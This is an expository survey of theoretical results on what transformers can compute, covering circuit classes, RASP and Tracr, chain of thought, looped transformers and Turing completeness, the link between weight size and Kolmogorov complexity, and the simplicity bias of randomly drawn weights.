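No other method computes parity at every length with a fixed number of bits either. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed precision confines fixed-depth transformers to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity. So a fixed-depth transformer needs precision that grows with the length to compute parity at every length in one pass, and slow growth is enough.

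RASP also allows any elementwise operation, regardless of how many neurons it requires. For example, the answer to `count % 2` switches each time the count goes up by one, so a feed-forward network that computes it directly needs more neurons for longer strings. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if their vectors can grow with the input. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers can also compute all of TC⁰ if blank tokens are added to the input instead. The added tokens provide working space to represent the simulated circuit's gates and each gate's inputs, which makes the computation wider but not deeper.

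Weiss and colleagues also tested whether RASP programs predict the size of transformer that a task requires. Their program for reversing a string needs two layers because it must compute the string's length before it can place the tokens. Trained transformers averaged 99.9% accuracy on this task with two layers and 23.1% with one, or 41.2% with one layer and twice as many attention heads. The sorting program also used two layers, but transformers with one layer reached 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each symbol of the small alphabet occurred. A RASP program therefore shows that a certain number of layers is enough for a task, but a different program may need fewer.

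The results of these experiments depend on both what a transformer can represent and what it learns in training. There are weights that compute parity, but gradient descent often fails to find weights that work on long strings.

### Compiling a program into weights

A RASP program describes the layout of a transformer but not its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that fills them in. The compiler first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It places every block in a layer after the ones it depends on, and gives each variable its own coordinates in the vectors so that the variables don't interfere. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

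One program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled model uses vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the answer. A feed-forward layer sets the number that records an x, and an attention head averages it over the tokens so far. Unlike a trained network, this one implements a known program, and Lindner and colleagues built Tracr largely so that researchers could test their methods for interpreting networks on such cases.

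A compiled model works only up to a length chosen in advance, because Tracr has to list every value a variable might take. It also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that standard transformers include. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which introduces a more restricted version of RASP, points out that the compiled counting operation needs weights that grow in proportion to sequence length. The same three-line parity program therefore compiles to a different model for each maximum length.

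A transformer can read a program from its input instead of storing it in its weights. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that takes a description of a threshold circuit, followed by an input for that circuit, and computes the circuit's output. The same weights can therefore run many different programs, up to a fixed depth.

### What writing intermediate steps adds

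A chain of thought, the intermediate tokens that a model writes before it answers, removes the limit on depth because each token allows another pass through the layers, which depends on the previous pass.

To compute parity, the model can write the running bit for each symbol of the string, using the written text as the memory that the step-by-step program needs. Given 1101, it writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last bit is the answer. To choose each token, it needs only the last bit it wrote and the next symbol of the original string. A fixed number of layers can find and combine these, and the model never has to count to a large number.

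Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of intermediate tokens affects what a transformer can compute:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a program can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can decide, and nothing that needs much more than n² steps or n cells of memory on a Turing machine |
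| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter limit for the second row, where soft-attention transformers with logarithmic precision remain within TC⁰. A few intermediate steps therefore add little, but one step per input token is enough for the cups example. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

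The positive results come from a simulation in which each written token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. No token stores the whole tape. To find the symbol the machine is about to read, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position on the tape, finds the most recent step when the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

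Finding the matching step is the hard part, because attention produces averages. At token i, the tape position x is available only as x/i, and the divisor differs from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to length 1:

$$\phi\left(\tfrac{x}{i}, \tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \frac{(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}}$$

The i cancels, so the same tape position always gives the same vector. The product of two such vectors is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, which lets an attention head pick out the matches.

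Transformers can keep solving new problems as their step budget grows. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of r ≥ n steps and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved in r^(1+ε) steps but not in r. A budget of n^1.01 steps is therefore strictly more powerful than one proportional to n. The earlier simulations, combined with standard theorems about Turing machines, only separated r steps from r^9. The paper obtains this finer separation by padding inputs with dummy symbols, under much the same assumptions as Merrill and Sabharwal.

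### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer gains depth by applying the same layers repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without adding weights or writing out intermediate steps.

Computing parity takes few rounds because each round doubles the number of symbols covered. In the first round, each position combines its bit with the bit one place to the left, which gives the parity of two symbols. In later rounds, it combines its result with the result two places to the left, then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover 1,024 symbols, and twenty cover about a million.

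*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses a similar tree of combinations to show that depth proportional to log n is enough to represent any finite automaton in a single pass. Its basic construction uses only the numbers −1, 0 and 1. This gives a second way to represent parity in one pass, with extra layers instead of extra precision. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a related result that a transformer of logarithmic depth can also decide whether two points of a graph are connected. A transformer of fixed depth would need a chain of thought of length at least proportional to n for the same tasks.

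A looped transformer can run any program if it can repeat without limit and its memory can grow. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies a version that repeats one block of layers and adds an empty position to its context after every repetition. Its weights have fixed precision, but its intermediate values are exact fractions and its attention is hard. Networks of this kind can compute every computable function that always gives an answer. Looping and writing out intermediate steps can also partly replace each other. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes work by Saunshi and colleagues on how repeated hidden computation can simulate a written chain of thought.

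### The conditions behind Turing completeness

A system is Turing complete if it can run every program that a Turing machine can. Researchers have often called transformers Turing complete, but always for an idealised version of the architecture, and the idealisations differ. An early proof by Pérez and colleagues assumed average-hard attention and unlimited precision. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), the proof also assumed that the model receives the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² at each position i.

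Later proofs require less, but each still lets some quantity grow. The table compares what they require to simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps and uses s cells of its tape. It includes a proof by Jiang and colleagues, which Brösamle and Eckstein describe as the only one they know of for a soft-attention transformer whose weights stay the same at every length.

| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | Layers and vector length | Context needed |
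|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Average-hard | Grow with log t | Fixed | Proportional to t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Soft | Proportional to t | Fixed | Exponential in t |
| Li and Wang | Average-hard | Fixed | Fixed | Proportional to s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, one long chain | Soft | Grow with log log t | Grow with log t | Proportional to t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, chain with summaries | Soft | Grow with log log s | Grow with log s | Proportional to s |

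Li and Wang's transformer keeps the same weights and precision for inputs of every length. Only its context window and the formula for encoding relative positions change. The window works as a queue in which, at each step, the oldest token drops out and a new one joins at the other end, so the contents of the tape circulate through the window. This slows the simulation, which can take t × s steps.

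They prove that a transformer of fixed size with a window of s tokens, where s is at least n, solves exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to s. The easy direction is simulating the transformer on a Turing machine, which only has to keep the last s tokens on its tape.

A single fixed transformer can run any program in its prompt by simulating a universal Turing machine, as long as the context window is big enough. Li and Wang also point out that a transformer could simulate Levin search. So there are weights that would make a transformer literally search over programs, at least in this idealised case, although the search would be as slow as on any other computer.

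### Which assumptions fit deployed models

Deployed models use soft attention, numbers of 16 bits or fewer for much of their arithmetic, a fixed number of layers and a context window with a maximum length. An upper bound proved for a more powerful idealised model also applies to them, so rounding cannot let a single forward pass compute anything outside TC⁰. But a construction showing that a transformer can run a given program applies to a deployed model only if that model has everything the construction uses.

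For example, limited precision can break Merrill and Sabharwal's method of finding the last visit to a tape position. For positions 1,000 and 1,001, the product of the two vectors falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the two positions become indistinguishable. Soft attention would also need enormous weights to concentrate on one of two nearly equal scores. Brösamle and Eckstein note that rounding can break constructions of this type at short context lengths, even with 32 bits.

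Their own construction is closer to practice. It writes positions in binary, with one coordinate per digit, so a match and a near miss differ by a whole unit. They calculate that bfloat16 is then precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The tradeoff is that longer computations need more layers and longer vectors, but both grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, which doubles when a thousand steps become a million.

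They also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly replaced their working with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one long chain failed beyond a certain length. Larger models did better on long chains. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, although the constructions with logarithmic precision suggest it should help. This is one task with small models, but it favours the account in which the model has to grow.

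No proof removes the limit on the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as a typical size. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, such a window has a finite number of possible contents, though more than 10^1,000,000. If the model always writes its most probable token, it must eventually either stop or repeat itself. Strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton, as is a laptop without external storage. This hardly matters in practice because the number of states is so large, but it means a deployed model can represent only bounded programs. The window limits their memory, and the number of tokens the model writes limits their running time.

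Most of these theorems concern deterministic programs with yes-or-no answers, whereas a language model outputs probabilities and usually samples its tokens from them. This sampling lets a model run randomized programs. For example, it can toss a coin by giving two tokens a probability of one half each, then continue according to which one is sampled.

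## Do small weights correspond to a short program?

Many settings of a transformer's weights compute the same function. Training usually discourages the larger ones, most commonly through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update. Musat proved that, in one idealised kind of transformer, the size of the smallest weights that compute a function is closely related to the length of the shortest program for that function. The theorem does not establish whether training finds those weights.

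The architecture is Musat's looped transformer from the previous section, whose context grows with every repetition of its layers. Its weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of a fixed step δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. For computable functions f that always give an answer,

$$\min_{\theta\ \text{computes}\ f}\ \frac{\sum_i |\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p}\ \sim\ \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

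Here θᵢ are the individual weights, K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The minimum is over networks of every width. With p = 2, the sum on the left is the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay pushes down.

Dividing by δᵖ makes a weight of the smallest non-zero size count as 1. The left side is therefore at least the number of non-zero weights, and equals it if every non-zero weight is δ or −δ. So the theorem is mostly about how few non-zero weights a network needs.

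The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions of the non-zero weights. At constant precision, a weight's value takes only a few bits, but specifying one position out of a million takes about 20.

### Turning weights into a program

To show that the weights cannot be much smaller than this, Musat describes the network in as few bits as possible. If it has W non-zero weights, the description takes four steps:

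1. Remove every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, since it has no effect. About W neurons remain at most, because each needs at least one non-zero weight.
2. For each row of each weight matrix, record how many non-zero weights it contains. This takes a number of bits proportional to W.
3. For each non-zero weight, record its column, which takes about log₂ W bits, and its value, which takes a fixed number of bits.
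4. Add a program of fixed length that reads the list and simulates the network.

This gives a program for f that is at most W log₂ W + cW bits long, for some constant c. No program for f can be shorter than K(f), so W must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f). Step 2 makes the bound tight. Listing both the row and the column of every weight would take 2 log₂ W bits per weight and halve the bound.

### Storing a program in the pattern of zeros

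For the other half of the proof, Musat builds a network that contains the shortest program for f and runs it. Using one weight per bit of the program would take too many weights by a factor of log₂ K(f), so Musat uses a square grid of mostly zero weights and encodes the program in the positions of the non-zero ones. For example, a 4 × 4 grid with exactly two non-zero weights has 120 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 64 possible 6-bit programs its own pattern, so two non-zero weights can store six bits.

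Given an input, the network works as follows:

1. One part of the network goes through the grid, one entry per repetition, and writes a 1 or a 0 into the newest position of the context.
2. When it reaches the end of the grid, the context holds the input followed by the whole pattern. A fixed interpreter, which is also built into the weights, converts the pattern back into the program.
3. The interpreter runs the program on the input. Each repetition of the layers performs one step of a Turing machine. Two attention heads copy the contents of neighbouring tape cells, a third sends the machine's state and current symbol to every position, and the feed-forward network applies the machine's rules.

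The interpreter is the same size for every program, and the part that reads the grid grows only in proportion to the grid's side length. So for a very long program, nearly all the non-zero weights are in the grid.

"Very long" is a strong condition here. For a program of n bits, the grid has a side of b = n/(log₂ n)². If k of its weights are non-zero, there are at least (b²/k)ᵏ possible patterns, so each non-zero weight stores at least log₂(b²/k) bits. Since k need not exceed n, this is at least log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n bits, and the following number of non-zero weights is enough:

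$$k = \frac{n}{\log_2 n - 4\log_2\log_2 n}$$

For a program of 2²⁰ bits (131 kilobytes), log₂ n is 20 and the subtracted term is 17.3, which leaves only 2.7 bits per weight.

| Way of counting, for a program of 2²⁰ bits | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|
| The theorem's leading term, n/log₂ n | about 52,000 |
| The fewest that give Musat's grid enough patterns | about 151,000 |
| Musat's formula for k | about 387,000 |
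| One weight per bit | 1,048,576 |

The part that reads the grid needs up to 29,000 more, and the interpreter adds its own fixed number. The formula gives 7.4 times the leading term at this size and still gives 2.1 times at 2⁴⁰ bits, which is 137 gigabytes. It comes within 10% of the leading term only for programs of more than about 2³⁷⁶ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The formula's denominator is zero at 65,536 bits. A better construction might do well at smaller sizes, as the second row of the table suggests, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

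This limits what the theorem implies about the functions in most experiments. For example, the program for parity is so short that the interpreter's weights would far outnumber the weights that store the program. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine which of two functions this simple needs smaller weights.

The network is also very slow. The grid for a program of 2²⁰ bits has about 6.9 million entries, so the layers repeat 6.9 million times before the program starts. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the sum of the weights does not take running time into account.

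### What follows for weight decay

Weight decay is closely related to minimising the total log loss on the training data plus a penalty of λ times the sum in the theorem, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalised loss resembles the two-part description from the section on Solomonoff induction, which adds the length of a program to its log loss on the data. But the two-part description uses K, while the theorem relates the sum to K/log K, so λ has to make up for the logarithm.

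Musat shows that small weights can correspond to a short program. Let B be the length in bits of the best two-part description of the data. If λ is close to (log₂ B)/δᵖ, the function that minimises the penalised loss gives a two-part description whose length divided by B approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that the complexity of the best program also grows without limit. If B is 2²⁰ bits, each of the smallest non-zero weights adds 20 bits to the penalised loss, so adding one lowers the total only if it reduces the log loss by more than 20 bits. B isn't known in advance, but a rough estimate is enough to choose λ, because overestimating B tenfold raises the penalty per weight only from 20 bits to 23.3.

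The guarantee applies only to the global optimum, the best choice among all weights and all widths. It doesn't describe how gradient descent moves through the weights or where it stops. No training procedure can always reach the optimum, because an algorithm that always found the smallest weights could also approximate K for every string, which no algorithm can do. The optimum also corresponds to a single best program, not to Solomonoff's average over all programs.

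Ordinary training also differs from the theorem's setting in that its weights are nearly continuous. Suppose a network replaces one connection of weight 1 with a hundred parallel connections of weight 0.01 that carry the same signal. The sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.01, while the number of non-zero weights rises from 1 to 100. When weights can be this small, weight decay can favour spreading a signal over many of them, the opposite of the sparse pattern in the proof.

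Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found through theory and experiments that weight decay also pushes ordinary attention layers towards another kind of simplicity, low rank. The effect arises when weight matrices multiply one another, as the key and query matrices do in attention. In a low-rank product, every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. Neither low rank nor sparsity implies the other. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of ones has rank 1 and no zeros, while the identity matrix of the same size has rank 1,000 and only 1,000 non-zero entries.

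### A stronger theorem and a weaker conclusion

The May 2026 version of Musat's paper has a theorem about networks that output one fixed string s without reading an input. The smallest number of non-zero weights such a network needs is between a constant times K(s)/log K(s) and K(s) plus a constant, where the upper limit comes from using one weight per bit. The November 2026 version covers functions of an input and closes the gap between the two limits, so that even the constants agree for very complex functions.

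The May version claimed that if the prior probability of each setting of the weights falls exponentially with the sum of their squares, the resulting probabilities of output strings match Solomonoff's up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The proof fails because it adds up terms of the form W^(cW) × 2^(−W), for some constant c, as though they shrank as W increased, but they grow. With c = 1, the term is 2¹⁶ for W = 8 and 2⁴⁸ for W = 16. The argument therefore gives no upper limit on the probability of a string.

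The November version instead reports a partial negative result. It considers larger and larger looped networks whose weights are all independent draws from the same distribution, which may change as the networks grow. There are two cases:

- If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the sum of the weights stays below any fixed value goes to zero. The small networks that correspond to short programs then almost never occur.
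- If the expected number approaches a finite limit, the network almost always outputs nothing and never halts, whatever its input.

The second case arises because the non-zero weights are too scattered to connect. To output anything, the network must have a coordinate of its vectors with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output. If a network has a billion weights, of which on average 100 are non-zero, the probability that it ever outputs a symbol or halts is at most 1 in 50,000.

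So drawing the weights independently does not give this architecture anything like the universal prior. The result doesn't rule out that a distribution in which the weights depend on one another could do so. It also doesn't settle what happens in ordinary fixed-size networks, which always give an output and which experimenters have sampled directly.

### Circuit size in networks without loops

In a network that does not repeat its layers, each step of a computation needs its own part of the network, so circuit size is a more natural measure than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Transformers also do this, but Jacot's networks have no attention.

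The outputs of these networks are real numbers, which a Boolean circuit can only approximate. Jacot therefore measures how fast the smallest suitable circuit grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If its size is proportional to ε^(−γ) and γ is 3, halving the error makes the circuit eight times as large. The results concern values of γ above 2. Jacot calls this range "harder than Monte Carlo" because estimating an average by random sampling takes a number of samples proportional to ε⁻². Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how slowly their test error falls with more data.

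Jacot defines a measure of difficulty from the growth in circuit size and proves that, in this range, the difficulty of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their separate difficulties, however many functions there are. The proof draws functions at random from the sum and approximates them at several levels of accuracy. It uses many small, rough circuits and only a few large, accurate ones, which supply slight corrections.

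The result makes the measure convex up to a constant. This is encouraging because descent methods do not get stuck at poor local minima in convex problems. Without such structure, no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute force.

To connect circuits with weights, Jacot uses a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values. In its simplest form, the sum is

$$R_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i |\theta_i| \times (\text{sensitivity of the output to } \theta_i)$$

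If this number is small, most connections are unnecessary. By a rough calculation, deleting connections at random and rescaling the rest until about R²/ε² remain would change the output by only about ε. The remaining network then translates into a small circuit. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of the sum, called R. Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction by combining circuits of increasing accuracy into a single residual network with a small R.

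The two bounds do not match. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the one found could have up to a million. R also depends on how smoothly the function varies, not only on circuit size.

Jacot argues that these results suggest training a residual network is an approximate search for a small circuit. But weight decay reduces a different quantity from R, and proving that gradient descent minimises anything of this kind remains a goal for future work. Even a perfect search for small circuits would differ from a search for short programs, because a short program that loops a million times may need an enormous circuit.

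### Optimising description length directly

Researchers can design a penalty that measures description length, rather than asking what an ordinary penalty measures. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed one for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* and tested whether an optimiser could minimise it.

Their objective adds the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the log loss on the data. The number of bits depends on a prior over the weights. They prove that, for some priors, the smallest total is at most a constant larger than the length of the shortest two-part description using any program within given limits on time and memory. As the transformer grows, these limits rise, and the smallest total approaches the best that any program could achieve, again up to a constant.

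The proof uses a compiler to build an interpreter for a universal Turing machine into the attention and feed-forward weights. The program goes into a sequence of learned vectors placed before the input, and the proof chooses the prior so that an n-bit program takes n bits to describe. Extra layers allow more running time, and a longer context allows more memory.

That prior is highly artificial because it gives zero probability to any weights the compiler would not produce. Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a second prior that can be used with gradient descent. It groups the weights into clusters, and a weight close to the centre of a narrow cluster takes few bits to describe. Every layer uses the same weights, so a longer running time does not lengthen the description.

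Storing the program in the feed-forward layers instead of the vectors before the input makes the number of weights in their construction grow with the square of the program's length. The matrices also have high rank, so low-rank compression does not help. Musat's grid grows almost as fast, but its zeros add nothing to the sum of the weights.

Shaw and colleagues tested the second objective on parity. They trained transformers from random weights and compared them with one that started from weights they had built by hand with the compiler. All the models classified the training strings perfectly, but their results on longer strings were very different:

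| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Log loss on training data, in bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The objective ranks the solutions correctly, since the hand-built weights have a description more than 3,000 times shorter and are the only ones that work on longer strings. But the optimiser never got near them from a random start. The experiment shows that a standard optimiser can miss a good global optimum even when one is proven to exist. It covered only one task and one unusual objective, so it does not show that weight decay fails in the same way.

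To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to reproduce its input, and the optimiser again ended far from the hand-built solution. The prior's clusters had merged into one during training, whereas the hand-built solution kept several narrow clusters, so its weights had a much shorter description. The researchers suggest that this merging may have caused the failure on parity, and recommend trying optimisers that discourage it or a different objective.

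## Do randomly drawn weights favour simple functions?

Small networks with randomly drawn weights compute certain simple functions far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. These networks are untrained, so gradient descent cannot be the cause. The result supports the volume claim that simple functions take up more of the weight space. But how strong the bias is depends on the architecture and the size of the weights. Also, a function with a short program does not always count as simple.

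### Counting the functions

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function they compute. If we draw the weights at random, the network computes each function f with some probability P(f), which measures how much of the weight space gives f.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these probabilities by counting. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output, which makes 2,001 weights. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total. Theirs was the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The experiment has three steps:

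1. Draw every weight at random.
2. Run the network on all 128 possible inputs in numerical order, and write its answers as a string of 128 bits. This string is a complete table of the function.
3. Repeat many times, and count how often each string appears.

There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the largest sample had 10¹⁰ draws. Some functions came up many times, although the network can express almost every function. If every string were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice in a sample of that size would be less than one in a billion billion.

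When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\, r}$$

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the tenth about 0.11%. It has no constants to adjust, and the way the researchers drew the weights made very little difference to the curve. Across all 2¹²⁸ functions, it implies probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10¹⁰ draws can check only about eight of those orders, so the probabilities of rarer functions are extrapolated.

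To find out whether the common functions are simple, which Zipf's law does not specify, the researchers scored each string by its Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure comes from a compression method that reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", each just long enough to be new. The alternating string 0101... has three words: 0, 1, and a repetition that runs to the end. The score is the average number of words, reading forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. The strings here have 128 characters, so the logarithm is 7 and the alternating string scores 21. Constant strings are a special case and score 7, while a random string of this length typically scores about 150.

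All the high-probability functions had low complexity scores. Probability also fell as other measures of complexity rose, including the number of operations in a minimised Boolean expression for the function. The plots leave out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance in 10⁸ draws gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸ even if the true probability is far lower.

A function that returns 0 for nearly every input also compresses well, so the network might merely favour lopsided functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this indirectly by training a smaller network on functions that return 0 and 1 equally often. The network still made fewer mistakes on the functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

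### Why frequent outputs tend to be simple

A bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* predicts this pattern for many systems besides neural networks, such as the folding of RNA molecules. If P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input produces the output x, then approximately

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

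Here K̃(x) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, such as its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. The bound therefore falls exponentially as K̃(x) rises.

The argument turns a frequent output into a short description:

1. A program that contains the map can run it on every possible input and list the outputs with their probabilities.
2. A standard code then gives each output a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so frequent outputs have short codewords.
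3. The program and the codeword together determine x, so the Kolmogorov complexity of x is at most about the sum of their lengths.

For example, if one input in a thousand produces x, the codeword for x is about 11 bits long. If the map also has a short description, x must be simple.

The bound requires a map whose description is much shorter than that of a typical output. The map must also be nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Its outputs must not be mainly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, because these have short programs but compress poorly.

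In the network experiment, the weights are the input and the architecture is the map. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the architecture's description is short compared with that of a typical function when the network has enough inputs. This is doubtful with seven inputs, because the complete table of any function takes only 128 bits (16 characters of text), and a program that simulates the network would be longer in any ordinary programming language. The theory therefore does not guarantee the result at this size. Dingle and colleagues find it "perhaps surprising" that the bound works so well for small systems.

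They also built a map that breaks the first condition. It multiplies a 32-bit input by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and outputs a 1 wherever the result is not negative. Over half the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these frequent outputs were no simpler than the rest. The matrix contains 1,024 random bits, so an output's pattern depends mostly on the details of the matrix. When they instead built each matrix by repeatedly shifting a single row by one place, a bias towards simplicity appeared only if that row was very simple.

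The bound limits how probable a complex output can be, but does not require simple outputs to be common. A map could satisfy it by giving every output the same probability. For a universal machine, the probability of x is also at least 2^(−K(x)), by Levin's coding theorem. This lower bound holds because the machine can run the shortest program for x, which coin tosses produce with exactly that probability. The lower bound is not guaranteed for a network of fixed shape.

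*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of this kind of bias. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), the outputs furthest below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few input strings are that simple, so these outputs have little probability in total. In a network, a simple but improbable function would come from unusually regular weights. Shaw and colleagues' hand-built weights for parity are regular in this sense, since they took only 870 bits to describe.

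### Large weights and the chaotic regime

Even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one, a random draw may still be more likely to give a complex function, because there are many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability.

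The cancellation fails if the probability falls even slightly more slowly. Suppose the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K). A function of complexity 100 is then about a trillion times less probable than one of complexity 50. But there are 2⁵⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they are about a thousand times more probable.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias by changing the width, σ_w, of the normal distribution from which they drew the weights. They varied σ_w from 1 to 8 in a network with the same seven inputs, ten layers of 40 neurons, and the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Large weights push a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs.

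In samples of 10⁸ draws, the cancellation was almost exact for the network with σ_w = 1, and total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. With σ_w = 8, nearly all the draws gave complex functions. Yet Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The average probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too low for it to appear in the sample. By comparison, under Zipf's law the most common function would be about 4 × 10³⁶ times as probable as the average one.

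Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, expresses the difference through the bound's constant a, which is 1 in the ordered regime and less than 1 in the chaotic one. A value of 1 also explains Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is roughly one divided by its rank. If about 2ᴷ functions are at least as simple as a given function of complexity K, that function has a rank of about 2ᴷ and a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ.

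So with σ_w = 8, an individual simple function is more likely to be drawn than an individual complex one, but a random network does not usually compute a simple function.

### How the architecture sets the preferred complexity

The size of the weights hardly affected the ReLU network in the first experiment, and Mingard and colleagues confirmed that σ_w barely changes the bias for ReLU. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which components of a network produce this difference.

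They mostly studied networks with two real-valued inputs instead of seven bits. They drew the weights at random, ran the network on a regular grid of points between −1 and 1, and treated the outputs as the pixels of a greyscale image. A smooth image means a simple function. Their main measure splits the image into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\, k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

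where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. They also used Lempel-Ziv compression and a similar measure based on polynomials instead of waves. The three measures agreed closely.

| Component | Complexity of the functions from random weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU, which resemble ReLU | Low, with a slight rise for deeper networks or larger weights |
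| Tanh, Gaussian and sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | Hardly depends on weight size |
| Residual connections | Close to the lowest level at every depth |
| Multiplying internal signals by one another | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |
| More neurons per layer | No change |

Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output or leaves it at zero, so larger weights mostly stretch the function's values without changing its shape, which explains the ReLU result. Tanh levels off, so large weights turn its gentle curve into something close to a step, which contains high frequencies.

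Teney and colleagues built a network that favours no frequency over another. It adds up waves of every frequency with random strengths, and its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. Neural networks therefore do not automatically favour simple functions.

These results do not conflict with Musat's negative result, which concerned looped networks of growing size, not ordinary networks of fixed size.

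### Random transformers

A transformer's residual connections and layer normalisation favour low complexity, while its attention multiplies internal signals by one another, which favours high complexity. So the result for simpler networks doesn't show which effect is stronger in a transformer.

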